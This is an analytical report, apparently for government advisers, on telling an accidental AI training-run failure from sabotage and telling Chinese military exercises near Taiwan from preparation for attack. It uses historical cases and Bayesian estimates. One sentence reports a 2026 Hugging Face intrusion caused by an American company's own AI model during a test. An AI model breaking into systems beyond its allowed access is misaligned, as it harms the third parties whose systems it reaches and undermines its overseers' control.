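In the best-known case of deliberate damage to AI training, ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with a research team's training jobs. The company said that rumours in China of 8,000 affected chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated and that its commercial models were unaffected, but it later sued the former intern for about $1.1 million. According to an anonymous online account, the interference went on for about two months while colleagues searched for bugs. ByteDance controlled all the logs and machines, so an outside government would probably not have found the cause any sooner.

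A state would be more patient than an intern. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings, so the breakages looked like poor engineering. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010. The New York Times attributed it to the United States and Israel two years later, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility. A similar attack on a training run might make the model slightly worse without stopping the run. A dramatic failure together with a power cut is a poor way to do secret damage, though a saboteur who wanted to send a threat might prefer it.

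People can also blame an intrusion on anyone until its source is known. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion in July 2026, and the public learned only five days later that it came from an American company's own AI test, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported.

Physical attacks on data centres have also happened. In early March 2026, Iran hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates while attacking targets across the Gulf in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that this was believed to be the first time data centres had been deliberately targeted from the air in a conflict.

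Amazon's early statements about those strikes gave outsiders very little information. *Amazon Data Center In UAE Hit By Unknown Objects, Triggers Fire* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that on Sunday 1 March the company's status page first described a "localized power issue", then said that "objects" had struck the building and started a fire. When Dey and Rajan (2026) asked for *Amazon's cloud unit reports fire after objects hit UAE data center* whether this was connected to the Iranian strikes then hitting the country, Amazon would neither confirm nor deny it. The company took more than a day to confirm the drone strikes publicly, doing so late on Monday (Fortune, 2026).

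Intent was harder to establish than the physical cause. An Iranian news agency claimed that the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted for its supposed military role, and Amazon declined to comment. The damage was also worse than it first appeared. A second group of Bahrain facilities failed in April, taking Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only there or in one part of its UAE region (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*).

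In July Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Nobody confirmed this. Amazon's status page listed the region as unavailable, but TechSpot reported that it had already been offline for months (*Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). The listing reflected earlier damage, so it was not evidence of a new strike.

The table lists what an investigator would look for. The times are rough estimates based on the cases in this section, and they apply only if whoever holds the evidence is willing to share it.

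| Cause | Typical signs | Who holds the evidence | Time to confirm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken chip, memory or cable | An error message names the machine; the run restarts without it | Laboratory | Minutes, or hours if there is no message |
| Silent data corruption | The loss jumps without an alert; tests may not reproduce the fault | Laboratory | Hours to days |
| Software error or bad data | Failure follows a code change, or recurs at the same point | Laboratory, cloud company | Hours for the main fault; days for a full account |
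| Power loss | All machines stop together; neighbours may see the same dip | Site operator, power company | Hours to locate the fault; weeks or months to explain it |
| Fire | Smoke, emergency calls, heat visible to satellites | Fire service, police, site operator | Same day for the fire; weeks or months for its cause |
| Insider | Changes made from a genuine staff account; trouble ends when one person loses access | Laboratory, police | Weeks to months |
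| Intrusion | Unfamiliar logins, altered files, unexpected outgoing traffic | Laboratory, cloud company, security agencies | Days to find the break-in; days to years to name the culprit |
| Missile or drone | Blast damage, debris, radar tracks | Armed forces, local authorities, site operator | Hours to two days for the strike; longer for the intention |

Governments hold little of this evidence at first, so how quickly they can diagnose the problem will depend largely on whether the company shares it.

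### When failures came at a tense moment

**The solar storm of May 1967.** On 23 May 1967 a solar storm severely disrupted the radars in Alaska, Greenland and England that watched for Soviet missiles. The Cold War was at a tense point, with fighting in Vietnam and a Middle Eastern war two weeks away. American officers took the interference for Soviet jamming, which commanders regarded as a possible act of war, according to *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues. The Air Force prepared more aircraft for launch, besides the nuclear-armed bombers it already kept in the air.

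The interference came from the sun, which had just produced one of the strongest radio bursts of the century. Solar forecasters worked in the same mountain complex as the officers responsible for air defence, and observers had been watching an unusual group of sunspots for days. When somebody asked one forecaster, Arnold Snyder, about solar activity, he answered that "half the sun has blown away". Snyder explained in AGU's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016) that all three radar sites were in sunlight at the time and that the interference faded as the sun's radio emissions did, a pattern there was no reason to expect from Soviet jamming.

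Al Buckles, a duty controller at the bomber command, told National Geographic (*How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967*) that the correction took about ten minutes. That figure comes from one man's memory and was published 49 years later. Knipp and colleagues also relied partly on participants' recollections, and EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that no detailed accounts survive of what each air base did. If the bombers had taken off, commanders might have struggled to call them back because the same storm was disrupting their radios.

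In February 1998, someone began breaking into US military computers while the United States was sending about 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Investigators traced some of the traffic through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. The intruders had reached logistics and administrative systems that the military needed for the deployment. It was reasonable to suspect Iraq, as the National Security Archive (2023) shows from declassified documents.

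John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said officials decided after about a week that they were "probably" dealing with hackers, but were still unsure about the foreign connection (Kozaryn, 1998, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*). Investigators collected computer logs from places such as Harvard and obtained a court order to intercept data. On 25 February agents searched the homes of two California teenagers, who confessed in front of their parents, according to a memo by the FBI's director (Freeh, 1998). An older teenager in Israel had been guiding them. Naming the culprits took 22 days from 3 February, when the FBI received its first report of the intrusions.

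The intrusions were real, unlike the jamming of 1967, and only the suspected culprit was wrong. The route through the Emirates had seemed to point to Iraq, but hackers can send traffic through almost any country. The teenagers had also used a weakness that computer specialists had known about for roughly a year, so exploiting it didn't require a state's resources.

On 12 October 2020 a grid failure cut power across Mumbai and stopped its trains. Indian and Chinese troops had been facing each other in the Himalayas for months, and twenty Indian soldiers had died in a clash there in June. The state government and two electricity authorities began separate inquiries into the blackout. It became an international dispute only on 28 February 2021, when the security company Recorded Future described a hacking campaign against India's power sector by a group it linked to China.

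The next day, 140 days after the blackout, the state's energy minister called it sabotage by cyberattack, citing preliminary information, according to The Week's *Maharashtra govt confirms cyber attack sabotage behind 2020 Mumbai power outage* (2021). A day later, India's national power minister blamed human error. He said one of the two teams that investigated had found cyberattacks but no connection with the blackout, Deccan Herald reported. He dated the attempted cyberattack on the grid to November, a month after the blackout, according to The Free Press Journal. China denied any hacking.

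Both ministers accepted that hackers had tried to get into Indian power systems. They disagreed about whether the hackers had caused the blackout, which is hard to show from the presence of malicious software alone, and the dispute was never resolved. According to NDTV, the national minister also acknowledged that the state had reported attacks on Mumbai's own control system. Human error is the better-supported explanation because two completed investigations point to it, but India's government also had a reason to avoid accusing China while it was negotiating a troop withdrawal.

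Experts diagnosed the 1967 case quickly because they already had the data and worked close to the people making the decision. In 1998 investigators had to gather the data from many owners, and in 2020 rival governments held it. An unexplained AI outage would probably be most like the 1998 case, because a private company would hold the logs and a hostile state would have an obvious motive.

Suspicion is sometimes justified, even though it was wrong in these three cases. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on the Viasat network, which Ukraine's armed forces used. It also cut the remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, whose owners had nothing to do with the war. The timing was not a coincidence, but Western governments did not formally blame Russia until 10 May, so officials who waited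 for a formal attribution would have waited through 75 days of war.

### What could be known by Friday

Some facts about Tuesday's failure should be available the same evening. Local people would notice an explosion or a large fire. The power company would know whether its lines had failed and whether other customers had lost power. A missile or drone strike on a site inside the United States would be very hard to hide, so the adviser could probably rule one out by Wednesday morning. Small-scale sabotage of electrical equipment would take longer to rule out, because someone has to inspect the parts.

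By Wednesday the company should know the order of events. Electrical recorders usually mark the time of a fault to within a fraction of a second, and server logs show when the servers stopped responding. If the power failed first, the outage is enough to explain the training run's failure. If the run stopped just before the power failed, the sudden drop in power use may have disrupted the electrical equipment and caused the outage.

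A longer gap would be harder to interpret, because a run on 100,000 chips stops so often that an ordinary stop would probably fall within the hour before any power cut. The adviser should therefore ask whether the run had restarted normally before the power cut. If it had been down since the morning and nobody could restart it, the company has to explain that failure as well as the power cut.

Restarting the run can provide more evidence by Thursday, if the site has power again or the laboratory can move the checkpoint elsewhere. Engineers can resume training from the last checkpoint on different machines, with the same code and data. If the run passes the point where it failed, the fault was probably in the old machines or the power supply. If it fails there again, the code or the data is more likely to be at fault. Neither result rules out sabotage, since an insider can damage machines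 or alter code, but either one leaves investigators much less to search.

The company will want to restart as fast as possible, but a quick restart can overwrite logs and scatter the faulty parts. On Tuesday night, a government can help most by asking the company to copy its logs, keep the broken equipment and list every recent change to the code and to staff access. This might delay the restart by a few hours. Concern about investors and customers may also affect what the company says publicly, so the adviser should ask to speak to the engineers and not rely on the public statement. A "power issue" on a status page could mean a tripped switch or a drone strike, as happened in the UAE.

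On Friday the adviser will probably be able to name the component that failed and the order in which things stopped. If an accident would explain everything seen so far, the adviser can say so, but it will be too early to rule out a break-in. The 1998 investigators needed a week to say "probably" and about three weeks to find the culprits, and a careful insider could stay hidden for longer.

The wording of Friday's report therefore matters. Investigators may be able to say "we have found no sign of an attack", but no one could have ruled one out in three days. If the report says "we have ruled out an attack", a minister may repeat that in public. If investigators then discover in January that someone had changed the settings on the site's protective equipment, the government will have to withdraw its statement, and people in Beijing, in Taipei and at home will be less likely to believe its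 next reassurance.

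## Telling an exercise from preparation for attack

Taiwan's defence ministry publishes a daily count of Chinese aircraft and ships around the island, so an analyst can check whether Monday's 100 ships are unusual by comparing them with years of ordinary days. To judge whether the crews are practising or getting ready to fight, the analyst also needs evidence from the shore about ferries, hospitals, fuel depots and reservists.

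### What is normal around Taiwan

Taiwan monitors an air defence identification zone, which is much larger than its national airspace, for early warning of approaching aircraft. Chinese military aircraft flew into it 3,764 times in 2025, 22.4% more than in 2024, according to *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026). William Lai, whom Beijing regards as a separatist, became president in May 2024. From then until the end of 2025, these flights averaged 319 a month, more than twice the earlier average. The number of Chinese navy ships around the island rose from about five a day to about seven.

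The air force has flown less in 2026. Connell's monthly totals, which include flights outside the zone, range from 173 to 294. The highest, in November, was 27% below the total for November 2025.

The PLA sends aircraft and ships several times a month on what Taiwan's defence ministry calls a joint combat readiness patrol. *Strait Snapshot, May 2026 Update* (Connell and Walberg, 2026) recorded four in May, and *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) recorded five in October. The four in November were on the 4th, 12th, 21st and 27th. All began between about 8:45 and 11:10 in the morning, and those four days accounted for 37% of the month's flights.

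The busiest day of 2026 did not fit this pattern. Taiwan counted 49 aircraft on 2 November, but its defence ministry announced no patrol. Taiwan counted none on 28 November, when it held local elections, and only about four a day during the week of the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. Politics may explain both lulls, but so may bad weather or aircraft maintenance.

Large exercises that Beijing announces are much rarer. These are the main ones since 2022:

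| Date | Name | What came before it | What stood out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | None | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | Ballistic missiles flew over the island |
| April 2023 | Joint Sword | Taiwan's president met the next Speaker in California | A Chinese carrier launched aircraft from east of Taiwan |
| May 2024 | Joint Sword-2024A | Lai took office | Daily counts of navy ships added up to 46 over two days |
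| October 2024 | Joint Sword-2024B | Lai gave a National Day speech | 153 flights |
| April 2025 | Strait Thunder-2025A | Lai called China a hostile foreign force | 135 flights; rocket fire at targets resembling a Taiwanese gas terminal |
| December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025 | Washington approved $11.1 billion in arms sales | Simulated blockade of the main ports |

Each exercise began less than three weeks after the political event and ended within about a week. Justice Mission 2025, on 29 and 30 December, covered the largest area. The PLA announced five zones, China's maritime safety agency added two, and Taiwan reported activity in an eighth. Some zones extended into Taiwan's territorial waters, and 27 rockets landed north of the port of Keelung. The exercise disrupted 857 international flights. But Lin and colleagues point out that the PLA sent no aircraft carrier and fired no ballistic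 missiles over the island. Beijing announced no named exercise around Taiwan in the eleven months that followed.

### The unannounced deployment of November 2026

On 14 October 2026 China's navy announced that the aircraft carrier *Liaoning* had entered the western Pacific for "routine training". *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) tracked it through the South China Sea, past the southern Philippines and north again, nearly circling the country. A Philippine military spokesperson saw "no cause for alarm". On 28 October Joseph Wu, the secretary-general of Taiwan's National Security Council, published a map of 53 Chinese ships spread from southern Japan to the Philippines, 34 of them warships, according to Reuters' *Taiwan Flags 'Obvious' Threat From 50 Chinese Vessels in Wide Sweep* (2026). The total number of ships passed 100 in early November and fell to about 70 by the 13th.

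Reuters reported that a senior Taiwanese security official, speaking anonymously, described this as one large exercise and called it "silent intimidation" of Taiwan and other governments before the APEC summit. As evidence that it was a single operation, the official said that ships from the PLA's northern, eastern and southern commands had worked together, that crews had simulated attacks on other armed forces and on cities, including Taiwan's, and that a submarine had fired an intercontinental missile from the Yellow Sea into the Chinese mainland. A foreign intelligence source thought Beijing had left the exercise unnamed to apply pressure without a diplomatic backlash. The air activity fits this account, since 111 of November's 294 flights took place in the first four days.

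Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reached a different conclusion. Yang thought the surge was probably "multiple overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise". Several public facts fit that reading:

- The *Liaoning* set out about three weeks before the peak, and China's defence ministry called its voyage an annual routine.
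- The number of ships rose and fell over several weeks, whereas a single exercise would more likely have had a clear start and finish.
- Most of the ships were far from Taiwan. The ministry in Taipei never counted more than 12 navy ships around the island on any day in November, compared with about 19 a day during Strait Thunder-2025A.
- Fleets of this size are no longer rare. Taiwan reported about 90 ships in December 2024 and Lin and colleagues record more than 100 in December 2025. Wu reported more than 100 again in May 2026, according to Fox News' *China deployed over 100 vessels near Taiwan*. One source told reporters that the December 2025 deployment was "apparently just routine exercises", the Taipei Times reported.

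At a press conference on 26 November, a reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry's spokesperson, Chen Xi, about an American think tank's claim that this was a large unannounced exercise before Taiwan's elections. Chen called the PLA's training entirely legitimate and accused others of hyping it, but neither confirmed nor denied that there had been a single exercise (transcript on the Chinese military's news site, 中国军网, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026).

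Yang's reading seems better supported for October and November as a whole, though the fleets may still have trained together for a few days at the peak. Much of the evidence for a single exercise comes from unnamed officials in Taipei. They see intelligence that the public does not, but their government also wants other countries to pay attention. Proof that the groups followed one schedule or one scenario would strengthen the officials' case.

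Observers also suggested different motives for sending the same ships: the summit, the elections, and putting pressure on Japan or the Philippines. Anyone who looks for a cause in the week's news can usually find several, and an AI announcement would have been another possible cause.

Both accounts describe practice, and neither mentions a call-up of reserves or a build-up of supplies on shore. China's defence minister was visiting Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November, and Chinese and American officers met in Shanghai from the 18th to the 20th to discuss safety at sea.

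### Signs of mobilization

To invade, China would have to move a large army across a strait roughly 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, supply it under fire and treat its wounded. Most of that work would begin on land. John Culver, a former CIA analyst, argued in 2022 that China would start producing many more missiles at least a year before an attack, and that the PLA would stop discharging soldiers some months before it.

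The times below are rough estimates for an invasion, based on past build-ups elsewhere and on reasoning, because no modern army has tried to cross the strait.

| Sign | When it might appear | How China could hide it, or what could imitate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial preparation: moving reserves out of dollars, stockpiling oil and grain | Months to years ahead | Sales through intermediaries; ordinary fear of sanctions leads to the same purchases |
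| Missile and ammunition production | A year or more | Extra shifts in existing factories; a build-up for deterrence looks the same |
| Reserves called up, leave cancelled, discharges stopped | Weeks to months | A call-up described as an exercise; a publicised release of only some reservists |
| Fuel and ammunition moved to the coast | Weeks | Underground stores and night transport; large exercises also use fuel |
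| Civilian ferries and cargo ships taken off their routes | Days to weeks | Ships switch off their tracking signals; the PLA regularly borrows ferries for training |
| Field hospitals and large stocks of blood | Days to weeks | Use of ordinary hospitals; medical drills and disaster relief |
| Leaders cancel trips; diplomats' families leave | Days | Leaders keep to their public calendar; illness or a purge can also explain an absence |

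Blood is a useful sign because refrigerated red cells keep for only about six weeks, so a large stock is wasteful unless someone expects to use it soon. Financial preparation is the least useful sign for judging a particular week, because China has good reason to prepare for sanctions whether or not it plans a war. Russia spent years reducing its dollar holdings before 2022, and Western governments still froze about half of its reserves.

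Civilian ships are a less clear sign of preparation for attack than they used to be. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, writes that China has spent years modifying ferries to launch amphibious armoured vehicles. *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, by Wang, Bernardo and colleagues (2026) for the US Naval War College, studies a large PLA landing exercise held in August 2025. Crews launched vehicles from ferries offshore and used a floating causeway, at several places at once and in good weather. According to The Maritime Executive's *China's Naval Drills Show Growing Focus on Capturing Taiwan*, the exercise included ships of the Bohai Ferry Group, a company with military links, and the landing sites were spaced much like Taiwan's main ports. An analyst who sees ferries beside landing craft may therefore be watching practice. It would be more worrying if most of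 a company's fleet stopped carrying passengers, with no holiday or storm to explain it, and stayed near military ports for weeks.

Leadership movements have also become harder to interpret. In late October 2026 the Communist Party confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior officers, including Zhang Youxia, formerly the PLA's top general, and Liu Zhenli, who had run its joint staff. A Chinese general who misses a public event is now at least as likely to be under investigation as to have moved to a command bunker. Morris and colleagues note that the PLA lost much of its senior operational experience through the removals. That may make an attack less likely for now, but the removals could also leave fewer people willing to advise Xi against one.

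These signs are far less useful for spotting a blockade. The PLA could declare closed zones around Taiwan's ports, as it did in December 2025, and then not reopen them. A blockade would use ships, aircraft and coast guard crews that already operate there, and would need few ferries or field hospitals. A missile strike could also begin with little visible preparation. An analyst who finds nothing unusual on shore can be fairly confident that no invasion is coming this week, but should be less confident in ruling out a blockade.

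### Egypt and Israel, 1973

In spring 1973 Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, strengthened the army at a cost of millions of dollars. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. No attack came, so Zeira seemed to have been right. Other officials became more willing to trust his judgment. Historians disagree about whether Egypt ever intended to attack that month.

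Egypt held repeated exercises beside the Suez Canal in 1973 and began another on 1 October. It called up reservists, as it had before. On 4 October it announced that it was sending some of them home, and about 20,000 left. Most Egyptian soldiers did not know until the last hours that they were going to war.

Israeli intelligence saw forces gathering in Egypt and Syria. Zeira's department explained the Egyptian build-up as training, partly because it believed Egypt would not fight before it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of both countries, which made little sense if Egypt was only holding an exercise. The department still rated war improbable on the 5th. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon, only hours after Israel began a full call-up, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the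 war.

The false alarm in May contributed to this mistake by making a second mobilisation harder to justify. But Israel also held a theory that let it explain away almost any evidence. An analyst who believes that China will not attack before it finishes modernising its army, or while its generals are under investigation, risks doing the same.

### Able Archer, 1983

NATO's exercise Able Archer 83 is the best-known case of the opposite danger, that a government will mistake an exercise for preparation for an attack. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons, after simulating a move through every stage of alert. Relations with Moscow were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft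 in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

Analysts and historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. A 1984 CIA estimate concluded that they did not believe war was close. In 1990 the US president's intelligence advisory board disagreed, writing that the United States might have unknowingly put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, using records from the former Soviet bloc, that Moscow knew it was watching an exercise. There is good evidence of some alarm among Soviet forces, but not that the two sides came close to war.

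From 1981 the KGB asked its officers abroad to watch for signs that a nuclear attack was being prepared, such as blood-donor campaigns and lights burning late in ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them. Asking for signs can therefore produce reports of them even when the people reporting see no threat, and the same could happen to an adviser who asks every embassy for anything suspicious. Moscow would have learned much more from reports of how many ministry windows were normally lit at ten in the evening.

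When American officers noticed the Soviet alert, Leonard Perroots, an Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in return. The exercise ended on schedule and both sides stood down. The advisory board later praised the result but thought Perroots had been lucky, because he had not known how worried Moscow might be.

### Russia's build-up, 2021–22

Russia gathered roughly 100,000 troops near Ukraine in spring 2021. Its defence minister described this as an exercise and announced on 22 April that the troops would go home, but the army left much of its heavy equipment behind. A second build-up began that autumn, and by early December US officials were telling reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops.

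Russia again said that its forces were training. It held an exercise in Belarus, north of Kyiv, that was due to end on 20 February 2022. In late January, officials told Reuters that Russia was moving blood supplies towards the border. On 15 February Russia announced that some units were returning to their bases, but Washington said that it had added several thousand troops. Belarus then announced that the exercise would continue. The invasion began on 24 February.

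American and British intelligence judged this correctly, but other governments had seen the same troops. French intelligence thought an invasion would be too damaging to Russia, and the head of French military intelligence, Éric Vidaud, lost his post soon afterwards. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy.

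The French argument was right that Russia's losses would be enormous, but it failed because Vladimir Putin expected a quick victory with few losses. Any claim that China will not attack because an attack would be disastrous for China has the same weakness. Xi's decision would depend on the outcome he expects, and people outside the leadership have little evidence about that.

Washington had also seen the spring 2021 alarm over Russian troops end without a war, but it still raised another that autumn. It reportedly had intelligence about Russia's plans as well as photographs of its troops. Governments that mainly count ships and aircraft will find it harder to explain why the next deployment differs from the last.

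### How frequent exercises wear down warning

Warning fatigue is the loss of attention that follows repeated alarms, and Taiwan's 2025 defence report describes it as one of China's aims. According to RANE's *Taiwan Report Highlights Evolving Security Orientation* (2025), the defence report argues that China wants to make its military presence seem normal, dull Western reactions, drain Taiwan's defence budget and always have a pretext for rapid escalation.

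People can quickly get used to a new level of Chinese air activity. In January 2024 Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's identification zone 64 times. In November 2026, the busiest month of that year by total flights, they entered it 202 times. That is more than three times the January 2024 figure, but lower than in any month between May 2024 and the end of 2025. A newspaper could accurately call November 2026 a record or a lull, depending on the period it used for comparison.

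New kinds of activity can become normal in the same way. Chinese coast guard ships patrolled east of Taiwan almost continuously from 1 June 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, June 26, 2026* (2026). That July, China flew an air patrol with Russia, carried out coast guard activity near Taiwan and conducted a rare missile test in the Pacific. Analysts quoted in CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026) said these moves were not necessarily coordinated but would make a wider range of operations routine.

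Repeated exercises tire officials until they stop reacting. The exercises also reduce real warning time, even for an analyst who never tires, because forces already at sea have less distance to cover and fewer unusual preparations to make before an attack.

A government can pay less attention to what the PLA now does every month and more to what it seldom does in training because of the expense or disruption. Few exercises are important enough to stop a country's ferry traffic for a month, for example. Raising the alarm at every large deployment would work less well. If Taiwan had called up reserves for each fleet of about 100 ships, it would have done so four times between December 2024 and November 2026, each time without an attack.

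### What Monday's deployment supports

The adviser should first ask how many of Monday's 100 or so ships are close to Taiwan. If 12 are close and the rest are between Japan and the Philippines, the deployment resembles that of November 2026. If 60 are close, it has no recent precedent.

A rough calculation shows how much such a deployment should raise concern. If China has a 2% chance of attacking in any year and the final preparations last a month, the chance that a given week falls within that month is about 0.17%. Four fleets of this size in two years would cover about 8% of ordinary weeks if each stayed at sea for two weeks. If such a fleet would be at sea in 90% of the weeks of final preparation, the likelihood ratio is about 12, and seeing one raises the chance that those preparations are under way to roughly 2%.

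Evidence from the shore can bring the estimated chance of an attack back down. Suppose analysts check ferries, fuel, hospitals and reserves and find nothing unusual. They might find this 20% of the time if China were hiding preparations for an invasion, and 95% of the time if it were not. An estimate of 2% would then fall to about 0.4%. A blockade needs less preparation on shore, so analysts might find nothing 80% of the time even if one were coming, and the same 2% estimate would fall only to about 1.7%.

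The 2% a year is invented, and many people would choose a higher figure. According to Reuters, General Ronald Clark, who commands US Army forces in the Pacific, said in October 2026 that his forces had prepared on the assumption that China could move on Taiwan as early as 2027. That is a planning assumption, not a forecast. Someone who started from 10% a year would end up at about 2% for an invasion after the same checks.

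On Monday evening the adviser can report that the ships are probably training, and that Beijing may also want them to be seen. A navy can practise a blockade and frighten people on the same voyage. The adviser can add that preparation for an invasion is very unlikely if the checks on shore have found nothing, but that nobody can rule out a blockade with the same confidence.

It also helps to write down in advance what would change the assessment. A Taiwanese official did this in October 2026, telling reporters that the *Liaoning* would seem more clearly meant to pressure Japan if it kept sailing north. For Monday's fleet, the adviser might list open-ended closures of zones around ports, ferries missing from their usual routes in good weather, or Chinese diplomats' families suddenly flying home. If none of these has appeared by Wednesday, the failed training run and the laboratory's announcement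 are not reasons to think it more likely that the ships are preparing to attack.

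## Judging whether the two events are connected

By Wednesday evening of the example week, the adviser has separate assessments of the outage, the ships and the laboratory's claim. The minister will now ask whether China did all of it. That question combines whether somebody caused the outage on purpose and, if so, whether that person acted together with the ships or because of them. If an angry employee cut the power on Tuesday, the outage was deliberate but unconnected to the ships.

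### Five explanations

| Explanation | What else the adviser should find if it is true |
| --- | --- |
| Chance | An ordinary fault, with similar faults in weeks when no fleet was out |
| One hostile plan | An intrusion prepared before the ships sailed; attacks the same week on things that matter in a war over Taiwan, such as ports and communications |
| A third party exploiting the tension | A real intrusion by someone with no part in the deployment, perhaps with false clues pointing to China |
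| A common trigger | A summit, election or storm that explains the timing of both events |
| Heightened attention | Similar faults in the company's records that nobody reported to the government at the time |

Governments have already dealt with a case of the third explanation. On 9 February 2018, during a tense period on the Korean peninsula, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Their software contained traces of code that pointed to North Korea. Within weeks, security researchers showed that some of these traces were forged, and in October 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. In the example week, though, Beijing announced nothing on Monday, and an outsider who wanted to exploit the deployment had about a day to notice it and strike. Only someone who already had access to the American site could do that.

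The two events may share a non-political cause, such as weather. Typhoon Champi approached Taiwan in October 2026, and Connell recorded no Chinese military aircraft around the island from the 21st to the 24th. A storm like that can also cut power to a data centre. If it did, an analyst who didn't know about the storm might suspect that the outage and the absence of aircraft were preparations for an attack.

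Heightened attention is the easiest explanation to overlook because officials create it themselves. If a government asks every AI company on Monday to report anything odd, it will hear on Tuesday about faults that engineers would have noted but not reported the week before.

The order of events also rules out some explanations. Ships that sailed on Monday cannot have been sent in response to Tuesday's outage. The Chinese laboratory could have timed its announcement to follow the outage, but opportunistic timing would not show that anyone in China had caused the outage.

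### What the timing can prove

The earlier estimates for the laboratory's claim and for Monday's ships used Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is a single multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding Chinese military activity close to the AI event (say, within two days before or after) if the event was hostile, divided by the same probability if the event was not hostile.

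The timing of an accident does not depend on when the PLA patrols, so the probability that it falls close to a patrol is the share of all days that are close to one. The four patrols of November 2026 each cover five days, which makes 20. The patrol of 31 October adds 1 November, bringing the total to 21 of 30 days, or 70%. October's five patrols covered at least 21 of its 31 days.

Nobody knows how often a hostile event would fall close to a patrol, but the probability cannot exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. (Without the patrol of 31 October, the limit would be 1.5.) Finding a patrol nearby would therefore barely change the estimate, even if every hostile event fell close to one.

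Large exercises are rarer, so a coincidence with one can be stronger evidence of a connection. If there are two a year, each lasting five days, then with two days added on either side, each covers nine days. Together they cover 18 days out of 365, or about 5%, so the ratio is at most about 20. The limit is higher for shorter exercises: Justice Mission 2025 lasted two days, and two exercises of that length would cover 12 days, which would raise the limit to about 30.

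Monday's fleet is between a patrol and a large exercise in scale. If two such fleets deploy each year, each for two weeks as assumed earlier, about 10% of days fall during or close to a deployment, so the limit is about 10.

The result also depends on the prior, the estimated probability of a hostile cause before considering the timing. Suppose the adviser thinks that 1 in 100 unexplained AI events has a hostile cause, which gives odds of 1 to 99. A large exercise nearby raises the odds to at most about 20 to 99, a probability of about 17% (20 ÷ 119). A routine patrol raises them to 1.4 to 99, or about 1.4%. The table repeats this calculation for other assumed priors.

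| Prior | At most, with a routine patrol nearby (× 1.4) | At most, with a fleet of about 100 ships (× 10) | At most, with a large exercise (× 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.4% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 in 20 | 7% | 35% | 52% |
| 1 in 10 | 14% | 53% | 69% |

One adviser can therefore put the chance of sabotage at 2% and another at 69%, even if they agree about the exercise. Their disagreement would be about how common sabotage is, and they would settle it by studying past failures. For an ordinary stop in a training run, even a prior of 1 in 1,000 is far too high. A run that stops 50 times a day stops about 18,000 times a year. If one of those stops were sabotage, the prior would be 1 in 18,000, and a large exercise nearby would raise the probability to about 1 in 900.

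### Why the true figures are lower

The limits assume that every hostile event happens close to Chinese military activity. But criminals and resentful employees have no reason to wait for an exercise, and a Chinese service that wanted surprise might prefer a week without one. If half of all hostile events were timed to coincide with a large exercise and the rest happened at random times, the ratio would drop from 20 to about 11. A prior of 1 in 100 would then rise to 10% instead of 17%.

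Attention has a similar effect. Suppose officials are twice as likely to hear about an accident if it happens close to a large exercise. About 9% of the accidents they hear about will fall close to one, compared with 5% of all accidents. That alone cuts the limit from about 20 to about 11, even if every saboteur waits for an exercise.

A coincidence is also weaker evidence when analysts decide afterwards what counts as one. Someone who would have been equally struck by a large exercise or a fleet of 100 ships should count the days covered by both. That is about 54 days a year if the two never overlap, which lowers the limit to about 7. If the analyst would also have accepted a hostile speech or a coast guard incident, the coincidence has very little value as evidence. The fair method is to write down the window and the list of military events before looking at the date of the outage.

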